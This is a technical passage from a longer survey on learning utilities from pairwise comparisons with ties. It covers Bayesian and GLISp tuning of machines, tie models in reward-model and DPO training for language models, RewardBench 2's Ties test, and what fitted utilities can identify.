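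The test also shows little about how the two methods handle ties. Bemporad and Piga entered each tie into the Bayesian method as two contradictory answers, one favoring each option, so that method could not predict a tie. The simulated judge reported a tie only when two values were exactly equal, which almost never happens on a continuous function without flat areas. The main test functions with flat areas were a step function and a two-parameter function that is constant over part of its range.

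Bemporad and Piga also tested GLISp with an inconsistent judge. GLISp tuned four weights in an image classifier whose mistakes had different costs, and the judge compared costs distorted by random errors of up to 15%. After 40 settings, the true cost was 2,244, compared with 2,585 for equal weights and 2,201 for the best known solution. GLISp thus achieved 89% of the best known improvement over equal weights.

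Previtali and colleagues left Brochu and colleagues' method out of their tests because it had done worse in preliminary trials, but they gave no figures. A later study by Menn and colleagues is a more useful independent check. It compared GLISp with newer Bayesian methods, including Astudillo and colleagues' version of EUBO, using noisy simulated judges who always named a winner. GLISp was still much faster. It took 9 seconds on a six-parameter function, compared with 33 for the EUBO method, and 94 seconds with 64 parameters, compared with 4,921.

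Menn and colleagues also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 parameters. GLISp's final controllers were competitive, but its cumulative performance was substantially worse than that of methods that searched close to a good starting point. GLISp is therefore a reasonable choice when computing time is limited and a bad trial does little harm, but a local search from a setting known to work is safer when bad trials are more harmful, as on a real robot.

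### A band inside the acquisition rule

Wu and Gardner found that EUBO tends to choose two settings very close to the estimated best one. A driver with an indifference band would probably call such settings equivalent. If the model includes the band, the rule can account for the likely tie and select a different pair.

Suppose the posterior for a new setting's lead over the current one is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how much information a noise-free driver's answer provides about the utilities for different expected leads.

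| Expected lead | No band | Band of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 2 | 0.00 bits | 0.16 bits |

Without a band, the best question compares two settings that seem equally good. With a band of 1, the driver would call these settings a tie 95% of the time, so a better question compares two settings where one's expected lead over the other is close to the smallest the driver can notice. The driver could then plausibly answer with a tie or a preference, and either answer rules out about half of the possible differences.

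Erarslan and colleagues apply this idea in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. After each answer, their method updates its estimates of the utility and the band. It then chooses the next option by max-value entropy search, using the probabilities of all three answers.

Erarslan and colleagues tested the method on seven functions, with 30 runs of 30 iterations each and simulated judges with a fixed band. The table gives the average regret of the option each method finally recommended. The second column is the share of random pairs that the judge would call a tie.

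| Test function | Ties | EUBO | Band fixed at zero | Learned band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy 13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin 6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

The learned band gave the lowest regret on all seven functions, and the differences were statistically significant on all but cross-tray. The fitted utilities also predicted other comparisons better. On Branin, they ordered 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 69% for EUBO.

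The new method's advantage depends on the size of the band, however. Without ties, EUBO had the lowest regret. The new method had the lowest regret on Branin and Levy 13 once the judge would tie about a tenth of random pairs, but it no longer did on Levy 13 when 94% of comparisons were ties. The simulated judges also followed the threshold model that the method assumes, so the gains may be smaller with people whose ties have other causes.

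Erarslan and colleagues also tested whether the acquisition rule can leave out the band if the utility model includes it. They kept the model and replaced the entropy search with a rule that adds twice the standard deviation to the mean. On Branin, regret rose from 0.020 to 0.047, or to 0.039 when they applied the rule to the difference from the previous option. Both versions also did worse than the entropy search on the other two functions. But these rules differ from the entropy search in more than the band, so a cleaner test would keep the entropy search and set the band to zero only when choosing the next option.

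### What to compare the new option with

GLISp compares each new setting with the best so far, Erarslan and colleagues' method compares it with the previous one, and EUBO in its usual form proposes two new settings. The right choice depends on what a trial costs. Erarslan and colleagues distinguish the cost of producing an option from the cost of judging it, and tested EUBO under different ratios of the two:

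- When judging costs far more than producing, two new options per comparison worked best, although comparing with the previous option was only slightly worse.
- When the costs are similar, one new option compared with the previous one worked best.
- When producing costs far more, it was best to compare each new option with several earlier ones.

When tuning a suspension, producing an option means driving a lap with a new setting. If the driver remembers the earlier lap, judging takes little time, so several comparisons per lap would be efficient. If the driver has to repeat the earlier setting to judge fairly, judging also requires a lap, and the second case applies.

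In their study of crash feedback, Menn and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated problems with the same number of trials. Average performance with EUBO was 0.85 when they compared new options with the best so far. It was 0.83 both when they compared new options with the last one and when they compared two new options with each other. This difference is small next to the standard deviations of about 0.12. Comparing with the best is a sensible default for a driver, but someone tasting food that has to be warm can compare it only with the previous sample.

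### Trials that fail

Some settings produce no usable result, such as a controller that makes a drone crash. Standard preferential methods treat a crash as an ordinary loss to one other option, and may test the same region again. In the crash study, the judge can also report that a trial failed. The algorithm then adds artificial comparisons in which every failed setting loses to every successful one. These comparisons lower the estimated utility around the failures and can be used with any acquisition rule.

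The researchers tested this on simulated problems in which about half of all settings failed. When they compared new settings with the best so far, the share of failed trials fell from 30% to 11%, and performance improved slightly. They also tuned three real robots. On a pendulum that had to swing itself upright, the method using crash reports had 4 failures in 20 trials, compared with 8 for ordinary EUBO and 9 for random settings. After they added a small weight to the pendulum, the methods had 6, 8 and 12 failures, respectively. Each method was run only once, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

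The benefit was clearer in the time each failure took. When three people tuned a quadcopter's backflip, a crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds and a successful one took 25. After 15 trials each, one person had a small flip, one had a round flip and one had a fast flip, so no single formula for a good backflip could have produced all three.

The algorithm records that each failed setting is worse than every drivable one, but it adds no comparison between two failed settings. This also avoids a misleading kind of tie. A driver might call two undrivable settings equivalent because both are useless, even if one is far too soft and the other far too stiff. In a model with an indifference band, that tie would count as evidence that their utilities are close.

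### Tuning real machines

Previtali and colleagues list several uses of GLISp in control engineering, including controllers for a chemical reactor and for self-driving vehicles, and a robot that applies sealant along a path. The crash study also lists collaboration between people and robots, but reports that the work on predictive controllers was done in simulation. Real trials with human judges are still few and small.

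Erarslan and colleagues ran one of these experiments at a laboratory that develops plant-based meat substitutes. An extruder turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous strand whose quality depends on temperature, water feed rate and screw speed. A new setting takes 5 to 10 minutes to show its effect. Three operators with different levels of experience each completed 30 iterations, 15 with settings fixed in advance and 15 with settings the algorithm chose.

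All three operators were satisfied with the final product. Each then tried one to four times to find a better one by hand, but none preferred the result. The study had no control group, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it beats an experienced operator working alone. Each operator reported only two to four ties (roughly 7% to 14% of answers). That is close to the rate at which the learned band began to help in the simulations, so EUBO might have worked about as well here.

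Extruder operators sometimes cannot choose between two samples because each is poor in a different way, so they need a fourth answer. Previtali and colleagues propose a surrogate that can handle the answer "I do not know", and the crash study leaves a "cannot decide" option to future work. Until such methods exist, an engineer can let the driver answer "cannot decide" and leave those pairs out of the fit.

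## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A chatbot developer has the suspension engineer's problem on a larger scale, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers usually solve this with a reward model, a neural network that learns a latent utility from comparisons and can score any response to any prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model, and finally train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

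### From language model to utility

Most reward models start out as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. The developer adds a small linear layer, the head, which turns the hidden state at the last token of a response into a single number, the response's utility u. The same network scores both responses in a pair. If d is the utility of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

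−log L(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)),

where L is the logistic function. This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the head and the rest of the network to reduce the average loss.

Each comparison pushes d upwards with strength L(−d), which shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. In the dial example, a penalty on the utilities kept them from moving apart without limit. According to Lambert, reward-model developers usually stop after one pass through the data instead, to avoid overfitting. But a second pass can help. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under many settings, and eight of the 18 best were trained on the data twice.

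### How this differs from a kernel surrogate

If the hidden states were fixed, fitting a linear head would be a kernel method in which the similarity of two responses is the inner product of their hidden states. But training also changes the hidden states, so the network learns which responses count as similar. In GLISp, by contrast, the user has to choose the distance and the width of the radial basis functions.

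Learning the similarities takes far more data than the two dozen answers a driver gives. Malik and colleagues used one set of 80,000 comparisons and another of 270,000. The language model GPT-4o labeled the larger set. Human datasets pool many raters' answers, so a reward model's score need not match any one person's utility. Like a GLISp surrogate, a standard reward model gives no measure of its uncertainty.

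The biggest difference is in how people use the result. GLISp's surrogate only suggests the next setting, and the driver then judges it, so a wrong prediction costs one lap. A reward model takes the judge's place. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to raise its average score, minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The best possible solution gives each response y a probability proportional to

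π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model.

A difference of d in reward changes the odds between two responses by a factor of exp(d/β). With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 55. If two answers are equally good and the reward model accidentally gives one a slightly higher score, the fully trained language model will almost always produce that answer.

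A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better language model. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks. But in reinforcement learning, all the decent reward models gave similar results, except that performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins.

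### Half labels, forced choices and discarded pairs

An early and influential project in this field did allow ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's comparisons of short video clips. If a person found two clips equally good, the pair received a label of one half for each clip, with the loss

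−½ log L(d) − ½ log L(−d).

This loss is smallest at d = 0 and is the same as counting a tie as half a win for each clip. If a person could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair, so a conflict between qualities did not count as evidence that the clips were nearly equal.

Many later datasets leave out ties. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with a chosen and a rejected one. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite a study that trained ten reward models on these data and found that, for many pairs, the average difference in reward between the two responses was close to zero. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses just ask what kind the user wants. One is still marked as chosen, although the average difference in reward is 0.0027.

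Other developers collect finer answers and then discard some of them. Raters for Meta's Llama 3 could call a response significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two grades and discarded the rest. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen2's developers generated several responses to each prompt and paired only the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

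Liu, Pan and colleagues argue for keeping the ties and generalise the half label. A label Z between 0 and 1 stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response, and the loss is

−Z log L(d) − (1 − Z) log L(−d).

The paper assumes that the average label, with a tie counted as half, equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 80%, for example, raters who can also declare a tie could choose the first response 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. The average loss is then the same as with forced choices, but the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so a limited number of answers gives a more reliable fit. The paper proves a general version of this advantage, and in its experiments, replacing some clear preferences with ties improved the reward model.

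The assumption gives ties a precise meaning, but a tie could also come from a rater who expects the population to be evenly split. The half label doesn't distinguish that answer from a report of no noticeable difference. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters what each answer means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This makes the labels easier to interpret, but raters must predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

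### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best possible solution in reverse. If a language model π is the best solution for some utility, that utility must be

u(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. It cancels when we subtract the utilities of two responses, so d depends only on how far training has changed their probabilities. The developer puts this d into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly.

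Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. Then d = 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, and the model predicts that a rater would prefer the chosen response 53% of the time.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry probabilities in DPO with those of the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded judgment. For a preference in the Rao–Kupper version, this is −log L(d − δ). They set the tie parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time, rather than estimating them.

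Their ties came from automatic scores rather than human judgments. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence, which were scored with a quality metric called BLEURT. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. For summaries, the researchers trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest d for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties.

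Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made its translations and summaries worse. The two new versions avoided this, matching the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. The table shows how well three of the trained models recognised clear and tied pairs of new Chinese–English translations, with β = 0.1 and the Rao–Kupper rule for deciding ties. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of d on the tied pairs.

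| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | d on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The first row shows what can happen without ties. The average d on tied pairs is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 13.2, so most pairs get a large difference in one direction or the other. The model therefore predicts an almost certain winner between translations of nearly equal quality. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the differences stay small.

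Ordinary DPO had to treat the translation with the slightly higher score as a clear winner. The experiment therefore shows that a tie model is better than forced choices, but it doesn't compare the tie model with the simpler half label, which also pulls d towards zero.

### Ties labelled by language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu used the Rao–Kupper loss with ties labelled by language models. They asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). The counts differ by a factor of about four, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge.

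They then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with ordinary DPO and with the Rao–Kupper version (ν = 5). To judge the responses, they used whichever language model had not labelled the ties. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose, and won well over half the time when all pairs were ties.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. DPO training normally starts from the reference model, where d = 0 for every pair. A tie gives zero gradient at d = 0, so a model trained only on ties should hardly change. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, trains on the dataset's forced choices between responses of about equal quality. The experiment therefore shows that training on arbitrary winners can be worse than not training at all, but not that the model learned anything from the ties.

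The researchers also tried to correct for forced choices in existing datasets. During training, their method uses the Rao–Kupper model to calculate how much forced choices shrink the differences in utility, and corrects d by that amount in the loss. With Pythia-160M, the share of test preferences predicted correctly rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at ν = 5. With Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO with Llama as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen. Prediction accuracy depends only on which response has the higher utility, so it doesn't show whether the correction made the differences the right size.

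### Learning the thresholds from graded answers

Human tie labels are available in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded the difference between responses from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). A grade of 0 means that the responses are about equal or that the rater is unsure. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, place thresholds along the scale of d and treat each grade as one interval between them. If a grade's interval runs from a to b, its loss is

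−log[L(b − d) − L(a − d)].

With only three grades and thresholds at −δ and δ, this is the Rao–Kupper model with δ estimated from the data. The seven-grade version has three thresholds on each side of zero. If the model puts every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all the utilities and thresholds by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss. The researchers therefore penalise large thresholds.

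They compared this method with three simpler ways of using the grades. One subtracts a margin from d, another multiplies the loss by a weight that depends on the grade, and the third converts grades into soft labels such as 0.95 or 0.75. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Data and base model | Learned thresholds | Best simpler method |
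|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 77.9% | 80.0% (weight) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 75.6% (weight) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 76.4% | 73.0% (weight) |

The learned thresholds were best in only three of the six cases, but no simpler method was reliably good. Averaged over the six cases, the thresholds reached 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for weights, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. A developer who can't try every method would do best to start with the thresholds.

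The thresholds helped more clearly with predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. Among reward models trained with the simpler methods and given thresholds afterwards, the best scored 16.1% and 48.7%. The thresholds therefore need to influence the utilities during training.

Afsharrad and colleagues also found that their method made fewer mistakes on RewardBench than the plain Bradley–Terry loss (282 against 433), a count that does not depend on the scale of the utilities. The average size of the wrong differences also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, but this is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds tends to shrink all the utilities, so correct differences may have shrunk as well.

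### A margin inside a logistic loss

Meta used a margin in the reward models for Llama 2. The loss was

−log L(d − m),

where the margin m was larger when the rater reported a stronger preference. Afsharrad and colleagues give one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A negligible preference therefore received the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and still counted as a preference, not a tie. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at larger scale.

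This margin works differently from GLISp's. In GLISp, a preference stops affecting the fit once the preferred option leads by σ. With a logistic loss, a preference keeps affecting the fit however large the lead. The margin only shifts the loss curve, which makes the gradient at a given d larger than it would be without the margin.

The difference is clearest when raters disagree about a pair. The table shows the value of d that minimises the average loss, with a margin of 1 for every answer and no penalty on the size of the utilities.

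| Raters who prefer the first response | Logistic, no margin | Logistic, margin of 1 | GLISp's linear slack, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 1 |

With linear slack, the best reward difference d equals the margin for any majority short of unanimity, so d does not reflect the size of the majority. The logistic loss with a margin gives larger differences for larger majorities, but it exaggerates all of them. Without a margin, L(d) recovers the actual share of raters in the majority. Adding a margin separates the responses more strongly, but L(d) can then no longer be read as that share.

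The exaggeration is also linked to ties, because the loss −log L(d − m) is the Rao–Kupper loss for a preference, with m as the threshold. If the training data have no ties, only the part of the likelihood that pushes utilities apart remains, and nothing in the data balances it.

### Margins from comparing two preferences

Numerical margins depend on raters using the grades consistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grades with a further comparison. A rater sees two pairs, each with a preferred response, and says which preference is stronger. The idea goes back to decision analysis and resembles the comparison of differences that Greco and colleagues asked for.

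If d_s is the difference for the stronger preference and d_w the difference for the weaker one, the loss is

−log L(d_s − d_w).

The weaker preference thus supplies the margin for the stronger one. The method holds d_w fixed during each training step, because training could otherwise lower the loss by making d_w negative, which would reverse the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to a fixed range and calculates it with a slowly changing copy of the model, since the loss was unstable without these measures.

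They built the method into DPO and tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. These scores determined which preference was stronger. The baselines were DPO without a margin, DPO with a margin of 1, DPO with the difference in scores as the margin, and DPO with the loss multiplied by that difference. The results for Llama 3.2 3B depended on how the researchers chose the pairs of preferences:

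- When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model predicted 80.0% of test preferences correctly, compared with 72.1% for the best baseline.
- When the researchers paired preferences at random, so that strong ones appeared more often as the stronger one, accuracy was only 71.1%. But the model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the best baseline.

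The first method improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones. The same conflict exists between predicting every comparison and finding the best option. Someone who wants good responses can tolerate mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, but not when one is much better.

Chittepu and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to compare the strength of 5,000 preferences without using the scores, and discarded pairs that it rated equally strong. With random pairing, the win rate against ordinary DPO was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score margins, although the methods were about equally accurate on RewardBench. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback picked the winners, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 mini only 69% of the time, so a test with human judges could give a different result.

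### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most benchmarks for reward models contain only pairs with a known winner. RewardBench 2 adds a part called Ties, with 102 prompts that each have several correct answers. A prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand with help from language models.

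The score requires every correct answer to have a higher utility than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" utilities of 3.0 and 2.2, and the wrong answer "brown" 2.0. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the correct answers differ by 0.8 and the lower one is only 0.2 above the wrong answer. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect the result, so the score works for comparing reward models with different units.

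The table shows some results that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are language models used as judges.

| Model | Average of all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
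| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average scored about nine points below the top model on Ties, so handling equally good answers is partly a separate skill. Ties scores were also less closely related to performance in best-of-N sampling, because none of the tasks used to test that performance measured this skill.

A reward model can do well on Ties without tie labels. Malik and colleagues trained a model built on Qwen2.5 7B using only pairs with a chosen and a rejected response. It scored 56.0 on Ties after training on their smaller dataset, 62.4 after the larger one and 87.6 after both together. One possible reason is that forced choices between equally good answers tend to go both ways, and the Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest near d = 0. This averaging requires many similar pairs, and it would not remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

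Newer scores are hard to compare with these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part because the paper's test format has one correct response per prompt. *VERA* (2026) includes it, but has the judge select answers instead of comparing utilities, and notes that its results are therefore not comparable with the published ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab's web page on *RewardBench 2* lists the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated, but does not assess Ties separately.

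The Ties test also measures something different from agreement with human ties. The test's design determines which answers count as equally correct, but a person might still like "green" better than "red", and a reward model that reproduced this preference could lose points. The test suits developers who want a language model to vary its correct answers, but a reward model for personal taste needs a test with ties that people reported.

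### Adding uncertainty to the score

A difference of zero can mean that the reward model has learned that two responses are equally good, or that it has learned nothing about them. To tell which, a developer can train several reward models and compare their scores. For the two responses about running, the score differences from the ten models in the study that Liu, Ge and Zhu cite had a standard deviation of 0.22. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of such models would predict that between 39% and 61% of people prefer the first response, so their predictions are consistently close to a tie. If the standard deviation were 3, the average difference would still be near zero, but some models would predict a clear preference for the first response and others for the second.

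A cheaper approach is to treat only the head as uncertain. Let h(y) be the hidden state of response y, so that the utility is the weighted sum w·h(y). If the weights w have a normal prior and the hidden states stay fixed, the utility is a Gaussian process with the kernel h(x)·h(y). The Laplace approximation then works as it did for the dial. Each answer about x and y adds

c × (h(x) − h(y))(h(x) − h(y))′

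to the inverse covariance of the weights, where c is the curvature of the loss at the fitted difference. The size of this matrix depends on the length of the hidden state, not on the number of comparisons, so the method remains practical with hundreds of thousands of answers.

In the Rao–Kupper model with a fixed threshold, a tie between two responses with equal scores leaves the scores unchanged but gives twice as much information about their difference as a preference would. This is because the curvature of the log-likelihood at a score difference of d = 0 is twice as large for a tie as for a preference.

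The developer can use the uncertainty to choose which pairs to show raters next, or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each score so that the language model receives less reward for responses whose scores are uncertain. However, a Gaussian process on the head ignores uncertainty about the hidden states. If the network gives an unusual response almost the same hidden state as a familiar one, the estimated uncertainty will be too small. Comparing the scores of several separately trained networks can reveal some of these cases, but not a bias that all the networks learned from their shared training data.

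A reward model can also output a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). The distribution shows how much the ratings of a response are likely to vary, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model was trained on enough similar responses to estimate this variation reliably.

### Whether to discard ties

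There are strong practical reasons to discard ties. Chen and colleagues confirmed that ordinary DPO works better without them, and developers who can generate more responses can usually get clear pairs instead. A tied pair produces no gradient at the start of DPO training, so much of the computing time spent on it may be wasted. The cause of a tie may also be unclear, as with draws between chatbots on easy questions. If the judge follows the Davidson model, discarding ties doesn't distort the estimated differences in utility.

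Most of the harm in these experiments came from the false winners that ordinary DPO requires, not from the ties. The half label removes the false winners without a new model or an extra parameter. Discarding ties also leaves the reward model without data on nearly equal responses, and the translation experiment shows that it may then assign them very different rewards. In reinforcement learning, even small false differences in reward can make a language model repeat one of several good answers.

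Discarding ties also distorts the differences if the judge follows the Rao–Kupper model. With ν = 2, it inflates a true difference of 2 to 2.52, whereas forcing a choice would shrink it. A developer who doesn't know which model fits the raters can avoid both errors only by recording ties and checking how often they occur at different values of d.

The evidence for tie models would be stronger if more of it came from people. In both DPO studies, the ties came from automatic scores or language models. The HelpSteer results use human grades, but they do not separate the benefit of the ties from that of the other grades. For now, it is sensible to let raters report ties, keep "cannot compare" as a separate answer, and start with the half label. A threshold model is worth the extra work when the developer also needs to predict how often people will find two responses equally good.

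## What the fitted utility identifies

An engineer can use a fitted utility to rank the settings a driver has tried, rank settings nobody has tried, estimate how much better one setting is than another, and average several drivers' utilities or weigh comfort against cost. Each use needs a stronger assumption than the one before, and a utility that predicts the driver's answers well may support only the first two.

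### Ordering the options compared

To rank the tried settings, the engineer has to assume that the driver's answers come from one utility, and the comparisons have to link all the settings. Suppose the driver compares A with B and C with D, but never across the pairs. Adding 10 to the utilities of A and B changes none of the predicted answers, so the comparisons do not show whether A is better than C. If the fitted utility ranks A and C, that ranking comes from the kernel or the penalty on the weights.

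Comparisons can also link all the options only weakly. Suppose the driver tries 25 settings and makes 24 comparisons. If the first setting remains the best throughout, GLISp compares every other setting with it, which gives a star-shaped graph. Comparing each setting with the previous one instead would give a chain. If each comparison measured a utility difference with the same error variance, the estimated difference between any two settings in the star would have at most twice that variance. The estimated difference between the two ends of the chain would have 24 times that variance. The Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, is 1 for the star and 0.016 for the chain.

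When no single utility fits the answers, the fitted order depends on which pairs the judge compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the Bradley–Terry fit then approaches the utility whose predicted probabilities are closest to the judge's actual ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-probability from using the predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. This average gives more weight to pairs that the judge compares often.

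For example, suppose a driver prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the engineer asks about all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the three settings equal utilities. If the engineer never asks the driver to compare A with C, the fit ranks A above B and B above C, and it predicts that the driver will prefer A to C 94% of the time, although the true figure is 20%.

More data does not remove this kind of error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities came close to the same target whether or not the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the judge did not follow the model, compared with 2.8 when the judge did.

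Pukdee and colleagues also state that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if, for each prompt, the process that produces the preferred response is independent of the process that produces the rejected one. A response's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. If a developer creates the better response by editing the worse one, this condition fails and the model may be wrong.

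### Ordering new options

Ranking untried options also requires the kernel or the features to capture what the judge cares about. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies utilities that are weighted sums of known features. If the judge makes no mistakes, the number of comparisons needed to predict new answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the answers are noisy, no such guarantee covers every choice of pairs, because a judge who sees only nearly equal options answers almost at random.

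The compared pairs also have to resemble the pairs the engineer wants to predict. Pukdee and colleagues start from the fact that a fitted utility orders two options correctly if the error in their estimated difference is smaller than the true difference. They call the true difference the margin, which is not the same as GLISp's σ. For any k > 0, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

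(share of pairs whose true difference is at least k) − D × complexity/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the data grow. The connectivity λ generalises the Fiedler value. It is small when two candidate utilities could nearly agree on the compared pairs but disagree strongly on the test options.

In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the true differences were large.

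Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

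SHP gave better predictions than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller differences, which fits its higher connectivity. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between the datasets. A developer can treat low connectivity as a warning that the training pairs may not cover the test pairs, but can't use connectivity to forecast accuracy.

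### Where a scale comes from

Utility differences measure strength of preference only if something fixes their scale. In GLISp, the margin σ fixes the scale, but only by convention. Many fitted differences equal σ whether the judge's preference was mild or strong.

An assumption about noise can make the scale more informative. Suppose a driver's utility is a weighted sum of comfort and grip, and the engineer only asks about pairs in which one setting is better in both respects. A driver who makes no mistakes always picks the better setting, so any positive weights fit the answers. Ge and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that even unlimited noise-free answers may not reveal the weights, although it is easy to predict more answers of the same kind.

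Noise can supply the missing information. Suppose the driver prefers one extra unit of comfort 88% of the time and one extra unit of grip 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weights on comfort and grip are 2 and 1. This assumes the noise is the same for both qualities. If the driver perceives comfort more precisely than grip, the 2-to-1 ratio partly reflects that difference in precision.

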